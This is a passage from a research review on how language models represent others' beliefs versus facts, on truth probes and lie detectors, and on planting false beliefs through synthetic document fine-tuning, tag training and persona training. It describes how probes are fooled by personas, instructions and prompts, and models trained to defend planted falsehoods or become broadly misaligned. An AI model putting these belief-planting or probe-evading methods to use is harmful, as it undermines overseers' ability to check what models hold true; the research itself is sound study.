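A belief in the slot can be stated in the text, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", or inferred by the model, as when Anna saw the cup painted blue but missed its being repainted red. Steele and colleagues attribute the inference to a lookback like the one for Bob and Carla. In models without fine-tuning, slices trained on one kind of belief largely controlled the other, with 74 to 97% of the effect they had on the kind they were trained on. Only inferred beliefs depended on who saw what. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases, whereas adding a remark about visibility to a stated belief hardly ever did.

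#### The router

If both colours are stored in the same format, something else must decide which one the model gives. Steele and colleagues found it at the last token of the question. There they swapped in a slice from a donor prompt about a different object in a third colour, for example a green hat:

| Question | Donor prompt | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup is" | Somebody believes the hat is green | Red | Blue |
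| "Anna thinks the cup is" | In reality the hat is green | Blue | Red |

In every test case, the model switched to the other colour in its own prompt. If the slice carried a colour, the answer would have become green instead. The slice, which Steele and colleagues call a *router*, therefore carries something like "answer with the belief" or "answer with reality".

The models seem to have separate routers for belief and reality. When Steele and colleagues substituted either router for the other, the substitute had at most 28% of the proper router's effect, and almost none in two of the three model families. They had set the limit at 30% before testing those two families.

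Swapping a slice found by optimisation might change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that slice. To check this, Steele and colleagues deleted the routers instead of swapping them. In OLMo-2, deleting the belief router reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and deleting the reality router reduced correct answers about the cup from 100% to 2%. Deleting a random slice made almost no difference. These results are the strongest evidence that the model normally relies on the routers.

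#### Is the stored colour really unmarked?

The model must store the fact that "blue" was only Anna's opinion, though not in the part of the activations that determines which colour it will say. Without that record, the router couldn't pick out Anna's colour. Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the activations at the colour words, and in one model the probe distinguished believed colours from real ones with 100% accuracy in nearly every layer.

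The experiments are also limited by their prompts, which use a handful of sentence patterns and four colours. A belief router trained on "believes" did work for "reckons" and "is convinced", but only one model was tested on this. The two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered the plain questions reliably enough on just one of five sets of prompts, though the 14-billion-parameter model did so on all five. In a check on the Qwen models, swapping a belief signal into a question already about belief disrupted some answers, when it should have changed nothing. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unnatural activations from the donor prompts.

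### Fiction, hypotheticals and yesterday

A cup that is red now can be blue in a painting or a dream, or may have been blue yesterday. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether models treat Anna's belief as a special case or as one of many contexts that differ from the actual one.

They trained a slice on one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random slice and 1 is the slice's effect on its own kind of context, its effect on other kinds averaged 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 in three small models. Slices trained on paintings transferred less well. A slice trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not among the original contexts.

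Belief was no more distinct from hypotheticals than from the other contexts. This fits the idea that models process content attributed to someone much as they process fiction, by tracking which context a claim belongs to. It is also consistent with the finding that belief and reality have separate routers, because the shared mechanism selects among contexts that depart from reality, and reality is the default.

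Combined contexts work similarly. For "Anna used to believe the cup was blue", the models reused the value slot but had a separate router for past belief. Combinations involving possibility were the exception. When a prompt gave one colour Anna might believe the cup to be and another she does believe it to be, models asked for the first tended to give the second. A model with this weakness could report a belief Anna might hold as one she does hold.

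Another experiment in the companion paper is relevant to what it means for a model to treat something as true. The prompt gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, swapping one slice always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Swapping another slice always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3, where swapping the first slice also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

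A model's report of a fact stated in the prompt can therefore differ from the information it reasons with. This makes Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use harder to test, because an experimenter may change what a model says about umbrellas without changing the information it uses to recommend one.

### When the fact is in the weights

In all the experiments on cups, milk and coffee, the prompt supplies the facts. The model has no knowledge of its own about the cup. It has read the sentence "In reality the cup is red", which arguably expresses the narrator's view, just as the other sentence expresses Anna's. The experiments show that the model can keep two stated claims apart and answer with the right one, but not that it can keep Anna's claim apart from something it learned in training. What it learned in training is stored in its *weights*, the internal settings that training adjusts.

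KaBLE tests models on false beliefs that contradict known facts. Newer models can give the claim attributed to a third person when asked for it, and their accuracy in judging statements shows that they usually know the fact it contradicts. But KaBLE measures only answers, so it can't show whether models represent the belief and the fact separately.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for what inside a model determines whether it answers from a claim in the prompt or from knowledge in its weights. They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", the question "Where is Paris?", and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. Each pair of prompts differed only in the instruction, and a model got credit for the pair only if it answered "France" when told to ignore the statement and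 "England" when told to rely on it. After fine-tuning on this task, models from three families succeeded on 85 to 95% of pairs.

Using a version of the swapping method, they found a single direction in one layer of Llama 3.1 that controlled which source the model used for its answer. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the model's position along that direction by hand. The model answered from the statement at one value and from its own knowledge at the opposite value, and it got 83% of pairs correct. Using the same direction in the ordinary chat version, which had not been fine-tuned on the task, got 73% correct, so the fine-tuning probably didn't create the direction. They found similar directions in the other two model families.

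This is good evidence that a model can have both answers available and select one late in its computation. In Llama 3.1, the choice was settled by about layer 16, and the answer appeared only around layer 24. But the prompts don't attribute the statement that Paris is in England to anyone. The instruction tells the model whether to go along with the statement, which is different from reporting someone's opinion. "Its own knowledge" means only what the model answers without the statement, and for a popular misconception that answer might be false.

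Nguyen and Salim come closer, since their prompts attribute a false belief to the user, while the model's knowledge of the truth comes from its training. They measured how much attention the models paid to the false claim just before answering. In nine of the ten models, attention was significantly higher when the model wrongly denied that the user held the belief. They then weakened attention to the claim while the model answered. If weakening attention merely made the model say yes more often, the model should also have accepted more false claims when asked "Is it true that X?"

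In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this raised correct answers about the user's false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while correct answers about whether those claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. Answering the two questions must therefore depend on partly different computations in that model. In the other nine models, the effect was small, mixed or absent, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

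None of these studies applied the router test to knowledge a model learned in training. One could give a model the sentence "Anna believes Paris is in England" and ask it to complete "Paris is in". Swapping in the belief router from a prompt about a green hat should then change "France" to "England". Deleting the reality router would be more informative. If the model stopped answering "France", the same mechanism would be selecting facts from both the prompt and training. If it still answered "France", the reality router would only find what a text presents as real, and the separation between Anna's cup and the actual one would be weak evidence of how a model keeps other people's claims apart from what it has learned.

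## Do truth probes read the model's view or someone else's opinion?

Researchers usually train truth probes on facts the model learned in training, such as which country a city is in. A working probe would show what the model treats as true, even when the model's answer differs or the prompt contains other people's opinions. But a probe picks up whatever in the activations best fits its training task. In simple test sentences, true statements also tend to be widely believed, likely to appear in text, and what a helpful assistant would say, so a probe might be detecting any of these.

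### Learning a direction from labelled statements

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short statements that a large model almost certainly knows to be true or false, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". They ran Llama 2 models on each statement and recorded the activations at the end of the sentence, because activations there affect whether the model calls the statement true. When they replaced activations from the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with those from the same sentence about Toronto, the model became more likely to call the Chicago statement true.

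Their method for finding a direction is simple. If *μ*₊ is the average of the activations for true statements and *μ*₋ the average for false ones, the direction is

*θ* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋.

The probe then scores new statements along this direction, like any other linear probe.

Such a probe could just be detecting likely text. In the largest model, a statement's truth and its log-probability had a correlation of 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. For negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" the most likely country, which makes the sentence false. A probe that works on both ordinary and negated statements therefore can't be relying on likelihood alone.

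Negated statements also help rule out the possibility that a probe detects close association, such as "Beijing" and "China" appearing together. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions separating true from false for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. The 70-billion-parameter model also used a common direction for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, where the 13-billion one used opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. They also made a model treat false statements as true by altering its activations, which is evidence that the model uses the representation.

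This is good evidence against some of the simplest alternatives, but it can't distinguish truth from common belief, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and it acknowledges that such probes probably capture the overlap between objective truth and what people widely accept.

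### Finding a direction without labels

Labels are also unavailable for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that doesn't need them, called *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions form a *contrast pair*.
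2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. Choose its weights to minimise the average, over all questions, of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

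The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. CCS needs no labels because it relies only on the fact that exactly one version of each pair is true.

The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", much as agreement rates alone can't distinguish sources that are reliably right from ones that are reliably wrong. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end, since "A and B" is generally true less often than A alone. A newer label-free method that Vicidomini (2026) describes in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* has the same ambiguity.

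Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with questions and incorrect answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on that model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe had not followed the model's output.

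### "Alice thinks it is positive"

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that truth is far from the only thing that satisfies the CCS formula. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two terms are then

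[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0 and min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

The penalty is zero, the lowest possible, although the probe's output depends only on whether the number of letters is even. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions, another probe sorts them that way with the same penalty, provided the penalty's second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

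The proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS probes in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word 100% of the time.

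Their best-known experiment uses an opinion instead of a random word. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. It then gives a review, adds "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and includes a question about what the model thinks. The replies "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative" form the contrast pair.

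When the prompt included Alice's opinion, CCS probes predicted that opinion accurately and no longer predicted the review's sentiment. Two simpler unsupervised methods, which look for the main differences between the activations in each pair, did the same. Farquhar and colleagues give these accuracies only in graphs. A probe trained on labelled reviews still predicted the sentiment, so the activations did contain it, but the unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature. In Chinchilla and the smaller T5, stating Alice's opinion once was enough for these methods to predict it instead of the sentiment, but a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions needed several statements.

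In another experiment, the task was to choose a text's topic. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, which she refused to name because she was an anti-capitalist. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, even though the prompt didn't include her opinion on those texts. They did well on other topics, and the simpler methods mostly gave the right topic, including for companies.

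The film-review experiment shows that these probes weren't detecting the review's sentiment, but it doesn't establish that they had found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the reply matches the one earlier in the prompt. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, which presumably makes her answer the more likely continuation.

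Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency checks to rule out features like "Banana", but they don't expect them to rule out other people's opinions. A person's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts, and a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

### Removing Alice's opinion

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to fix the method by changing its second step. They average the activations of the two versions in each contrast pair, which largely cancels the difference between the answers. They group pairs with similar averages. Within each group, they subtract the average "positive" activation from the positive activations and the average "negative" activation from the negative ones.

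Suppose one group contains all the prompts in which Alice thinks the review is positive. Every "positive" reply in that group agrees with her and every "negative" reply disagrees, so subtracting the averages removes her opinion. The sentiment of the reviews still varies within the group, so the probe can still find it.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review experiments on Mistral 7B. The figures are accuracies in judging the reviews, and CRC-TPC is one of the simpler unsupervised methods:

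| What the prompt contained | Method | Original version | With grouping | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| A random word | CRC-TPC | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | CRC-TPC | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The repair recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but almost none for CRC-TPC when the prompt contained Alice's opinion. The original problem was also milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In Mistral, adding Alice's opinion reduced most CCS probes to chance accuracy, but only a few probes tracked her opinion. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of three models.

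Laurito and colleagues also tested whether grouping makes a probe insensitive to who is supposed to be answering. They gave Mistral true and false claims, either plainly or with a version of the "Professor Smith" introduction that Lin and colleagues had used on TruthfulQA. The original CCS was right 66% of the time with the plain prompt and 76% with the professor, compared with 65% and 76% with grouping. They say that their method removes distracting features but does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. Grouping works on the Alice prompts because her opinion divides them into two visible groups, whereas prompts that always invoke the same professor aren't divided in this way.

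### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In the experiments with Alice, no one knew in advance what the model had learned about her. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a known difference between speakers into their models. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". With Bob in the prompt, the models were trained to call a sum correct if its first digit was one too high, and to place a city in the northern hemisphere if it was in the eastern hemisphere.

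Some of the prompts ask directly what the character thinks, such as whether Bob thinks a given city is in the northern hemisphere. In those prompts, the wrong answer is a view attributed to the character, and a truth probe should disagree with it.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. They expressed each result as a share of the AUROC gap between a probe trained to give Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in prompts with Alice.

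The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's output, so a researcher who chose the wrong layer could read Bob's answers instead.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the hard questions when trained only on easy questions with Alice. It recovered only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts, even though it was invented to work on unlabelled data like this. It was also sensitive to wording. In Mistral 7B, varying the phrasing of the prompts cut the share it recovered from 67% to roughly zero, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

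Mallen and colleagues also tested anomaly detection, an idea from research on eliciting latent knowledge. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that departed from it. On hard questions, this distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, although the detector was built without any of Bob's prompts. Such a detector can flag a change in the scores but can't identify the right answer.

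These results are the most encouraging in this line of research, since the probes mostly still tracked the facts when the model's answer changed. But Alice was always right, so a probe that read "what Alice would say", even in a prompt about Bob, would have passed the same tests. The models had also just been fine-tuned to answer correctly for Alice, which may have made the truth easier to find than in an ordinary model.

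### Truth, likelihood or coherence?

Models might learn to represent truth because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in pre-trained models.

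This explains how a truth direction could arise without anyone training for it. But for a model trained on web text, a direction for "what reliable-looking sources say" would be about as useful.

Probes also respond to whether a statement fits the text before it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, and then a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. In one Llama 2 model, a supervised probe gave conclusions an average probability of 50% without a premise, 92% after a supporting premise and 10% after a contradicting one. This is reasonable if the probe measures what is true given the premises. But for probes trained on sentences without context, an unrelated premise or random characters often changed the probe's output about as much as the relevant premise did. Training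 with premises reduced this effect to roughly half.

Schouten and colleagues also compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the probe's readings in later layers depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. If so, a user could shift a truth probe's reading merely by asserting a claim. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also warn that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

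*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) identifies three further assumptions that probes often rely on. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction, so anything not true must be false. The second is that the labels people give statements match what the model has learned. The third is that the last token of a sentence contains the whole signal.

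To test the first assumption, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. Ordinary probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even when allowed to abstain. The researchers then built a probe that has separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither", uses every token, and learns which tokens matter. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, it transferred better to new subjects than the other probes they tested. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites.

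They also pushed the models' activations along each probe's direction and measured how much more this affected the correct word than a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for the new probe and 0.155 for the difference-of-averages method of Marks and Tegmark. The new probe is therefore better at finding something the models use.

A "neither" category matters because a model may have no view on a claim that it attributes to someone, and a two-way probe would still label the claim true or false. But invented names differ from real ones in many ways, so the probe might partly be detecting unfamiliar words. The statements also contain no speakers, so the probe's success doesn't show whether its output would still match the facts if the prompt said that Anna believed the opposite.

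### Changing the opinion without changing the fact

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this more directly than anyone before them. Their prompt asks the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42. It says that this describes Nora's view and that the reply may agree or disagree with it. The researchers then supply either "42" or "13" as the model's answer and read the probe. A probe that tracks the facts should score "42" higher.

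Two other tests set truth against features that usually accompany it. In one, a game rewards wrong answers until a wrong answer is much the likelier continuation. In the other, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them. These are the AUROCs for several probes on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

| What the probe learned from | Truth against likelihood | Truth against Nora's belief | Truth against the instruction |
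|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

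The probe trained on plain statements, following Marks and Tegmark, was not misled by likelihood but did little better than chance when Nora's belief conflicted with the facts. Every existing probe in the table ranked answers almost backwards when the true answer broke a formatting instruction. The probes had apparently learned to detect something like obedience, which correlates with truth in ordinary chats.

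The researchers trained the new probe on plain and negated statements, and on questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. They labelled the answers by whether they were factually true, so tracking how likely an answer was, or whether it obeyed the prompt, would not help the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly explains the probe's perfect scores, and they expect that other misleading features remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when the prompt assigned a persona that rejects established facts.

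Their data include only questions that the assistant normally answers correctly, so the truth always matches the assistant's usual answer. A probe that tracked the model's own view should follow the model's mistakes, but these questions can't test whether it does.

Nora is also always wrong in these tests. The true answer is therefore always the one that disagrees with her, and a probe that detected only disagreement would score 1.000. Adding prompts in which she is right would separate the two:

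| Nora believes | Answer supplied | Is it true? | Does it agree with Nora? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | Yes | Yes |
| 42 | 13 | No | No |
| 13 | 42 | Yes | No |
| 13 | 13 | No | Yes |

A truth probe should give high scores in the first and third rows. A probe for agreement with Nora would score the first and fourth high, and a probe for disagreement with her the second and third. Farquhar and colleagues varied Alice's opinion independently of the reviews, but their prompts supplied the reviews and encouraged the model to copy her. A convincing probe would have to pass this test on facts the model learned in training, with prompts that give the model no reason to repeat the character's opinion. Its scores should stay the same when only that opinion changes.

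## Does a model come to believe what it is made to say?

People can make a model assert a false claim by giving it a role, stating the claim in its prompt, or training it on text that treats the claim as true. The model may then just repeat the claim, or it may also reason from it and defend it. Recent experiments show that the result depends heavily on the method.

### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. *Belief depth* is their term for how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. They measure three aspects of it:

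- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- *Robustness* is whether the claim survives a challenge. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
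- *Internal representation* is whether a truth probe reads the claim as true.

The researchers compared three ways of planting a claim in a model. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to convince the model, and the researchers kept the most effective one. Mechanistic editing changes the weights that seem to store a fact. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model further on documents written as though the claim were true. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

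Mechanistic editing mostly failed. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the claim in related tasks, so the two methods looked about equally good on those tasks. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the model challenging them. Extra thinking time made little difference. In one case, a model noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F.

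Claims that contradict basic knowledge didn't take hold as firmly. One model was trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

Slocum and colleagues found that prompting and synthetic documents both caused a standard truth probe to classify most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A prompt can therefore change a probe's output without making the model defend the claim. This fits the finding by Schouten and colleagues that truth probes respond to what the preceding text asserts.

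The researchers then trained probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts they hadn't planted. For each of the 60 claims, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the falsehoods planted with documents, but they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events before then. Even when a probe identifies a falsehood, the model may not disbelieve it. The probe may instead have detected traces of words that express surprise, which are unusually common in the generated documents.

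Training on documents probably works better than prompting because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the original fact is still available when someone challenges the claim. But changing the weights isn't enough. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions about the claim but much worse on tasks that required reasoning from it. Seeing the claim in many contexts apparently connects it to what else the model knows.

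### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a label could stop a model from learning a claim. They put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. When asked about such a document, the model easily recognised that it was false. Yet training on the documents still taught it the claims, and the notices reduced this effect only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

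It made little difference either whether the documents credited the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments did affect how much a model learned, but only after many examples had shown which tag was reliable.

An instruction to pretend was more effective. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began by telling the model that the following facts were false but that it must act as if they were true. When the researchers removed this instruction for testing, the model no longer asserted the false claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents helped only partly.

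These results suggest that labelling a claim may not be enough to make a model attribute it to someone else instead of believing it. In the documents marked as false, the notice preceded hundreds of words written as though the claim were true, and training rewarded the model for predicting those words. The instruction to pretend gave the model a role to which it could attribute the words. However, these experiments trained a finished chatbot on tens of thousands of repetitions of one claim, so they don't show whether labels would work for a model that had learned to rely on them from the start of its training.

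### Playing Darwin

If pretending leaves a model's own beliefs unchanged, a model trained to play a historical figure should be able to state that person's mistaken beliefs without coming to hold them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* Their 15 historical personas were ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

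For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They generated another 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that tracks only the facts should treat both sets alike. If its readings move towards "true" for the first set but not the second, the role has affected them.

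They induced the personas in four ways:

- A *system prompt*, an instruction placed before the conversation, described the character, the period and what the person could have known.
- *Examples in the prompt* gave up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the person.
- *Persona fine-tuning* trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- *Character training* began with a written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.

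For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Earlier studies had found that such narrow training can make a model *broadly misaligned*, meaning that it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This model gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time.

#### What the figures measure

Each model's probe scores were rescaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. A change of +0.05 is therefore a twentieth of the way from the false average to the true average. It does not mean the model became 5 percentage points more confident.

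The researchers also wrote each false claim into a conversation as the model's own earlier answer, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A separate question tested whether the model would reason from the claim. The main results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters were:

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
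| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the first column aren't directly comparable. The +0.05 measures the movement of falsehoods the persona would have believed. The +0.124 is how much further those falsehoods moved than the ones the persona would have rejected. The +0.28 is for a different set of statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The behavioural figures for the model trained on medical advice cover 13 categories, which also include conspiracy theories and simple errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany".

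The +0.124 also comes from layer 30, and the +0.28 from layer 56. In the original model, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance around layer 30 when the statements were in chat format, but it worked well at layer 56. At layer 56, the figure for character training was +0.201, while persona fine-tuning showed no such effect on the same measure, so the difference between the two methods doesn't depend on layer 30.

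#### Acting and believing

Persona fine-tuning made the models take on the character's identity in 98.4% of answers to questions about who they were. Yet they usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character. They didn't back down from everything, as a persona with a modest manner might. They defended 64.9% of true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 0.5% of falsehoods that the character would have rejected. Whether the models defended a statement apparently depended somewhat on whether the character believed it, and much more on whether it was true.

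A system prompt alone also made the model adopt the persona, but it did not make the probe classify the persona's false beliefs as true. Probe scores fell for all kinds of statement, including true ones, but fell least for those false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that prompts can mislead truth probes. The results probably differ because their prompts argued for one particular claim, whereas a description of Darwin and his period need not mention the aether.

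The results of character training are harder to interpret. The character-trained model defended its persona's false beliefs in most cases and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But it was still instructed to play the character during these tests, and a model that had only become better at acting would also defend Darwin's beliefs more consistently. The behaviour alone doesn't show that the model had adopted those beliefs. The probe readings are better evidence that it had, but the size of the gap they measure is uncertain. At layer 56, the original model's probe measured a gap of only +0.04, while a probe retrained on the character-trained model measured +0.201. Rescaling the original probe to fit the character-trained model raised its reading to +0.39.

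Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether their probe was just detecting what the persona would say. They trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This makes it unlikely that the original probe was simply detecting what the persona would say, but it doesn't resolve their doubt about whether that probe tracks coherence instead of belief.

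The model trained on bad medical advice defended falsehoods in every category, including simple factual errors whose probe scores barely moved. It also defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% versus 35%). Its defence rate therefore partly reflects a general tendency to defend false statements. The probe's result was more specific, since scores for statements about atrocities moved most in all three model families tested.

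The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from role-play. A model trained on examples of Ada Lovelace's answers defended 3.3% of its false claims, while a model trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice defended 45.8%. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that role-play selects a character the model already has, in line with the persona selection model, while training on bad advice changes how the model connects harm, authority and truth more generally.

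### Teaching a model what a tag means

A model usually continues to attribute a claim in a prompt to its source. If it is given a false claim labelled as a fact, it may go along with it, but it will tend to mention that the information came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove that attribution by training a model to trust whatever a tag contained, a method they call *prompt-conditioned* synthetic document fine-tuning.

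Their figures for belief in new facts, which rose from 0.09 to 0.86, count an answer only if neither it nor the model's written reasoning names the tag or the prompt as the source. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, a trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, then calculated the age from it.

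The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have made them easier. Sutradhar and Roger also tested false claims from two public datasets. The effect was weaker there, with belief rising from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

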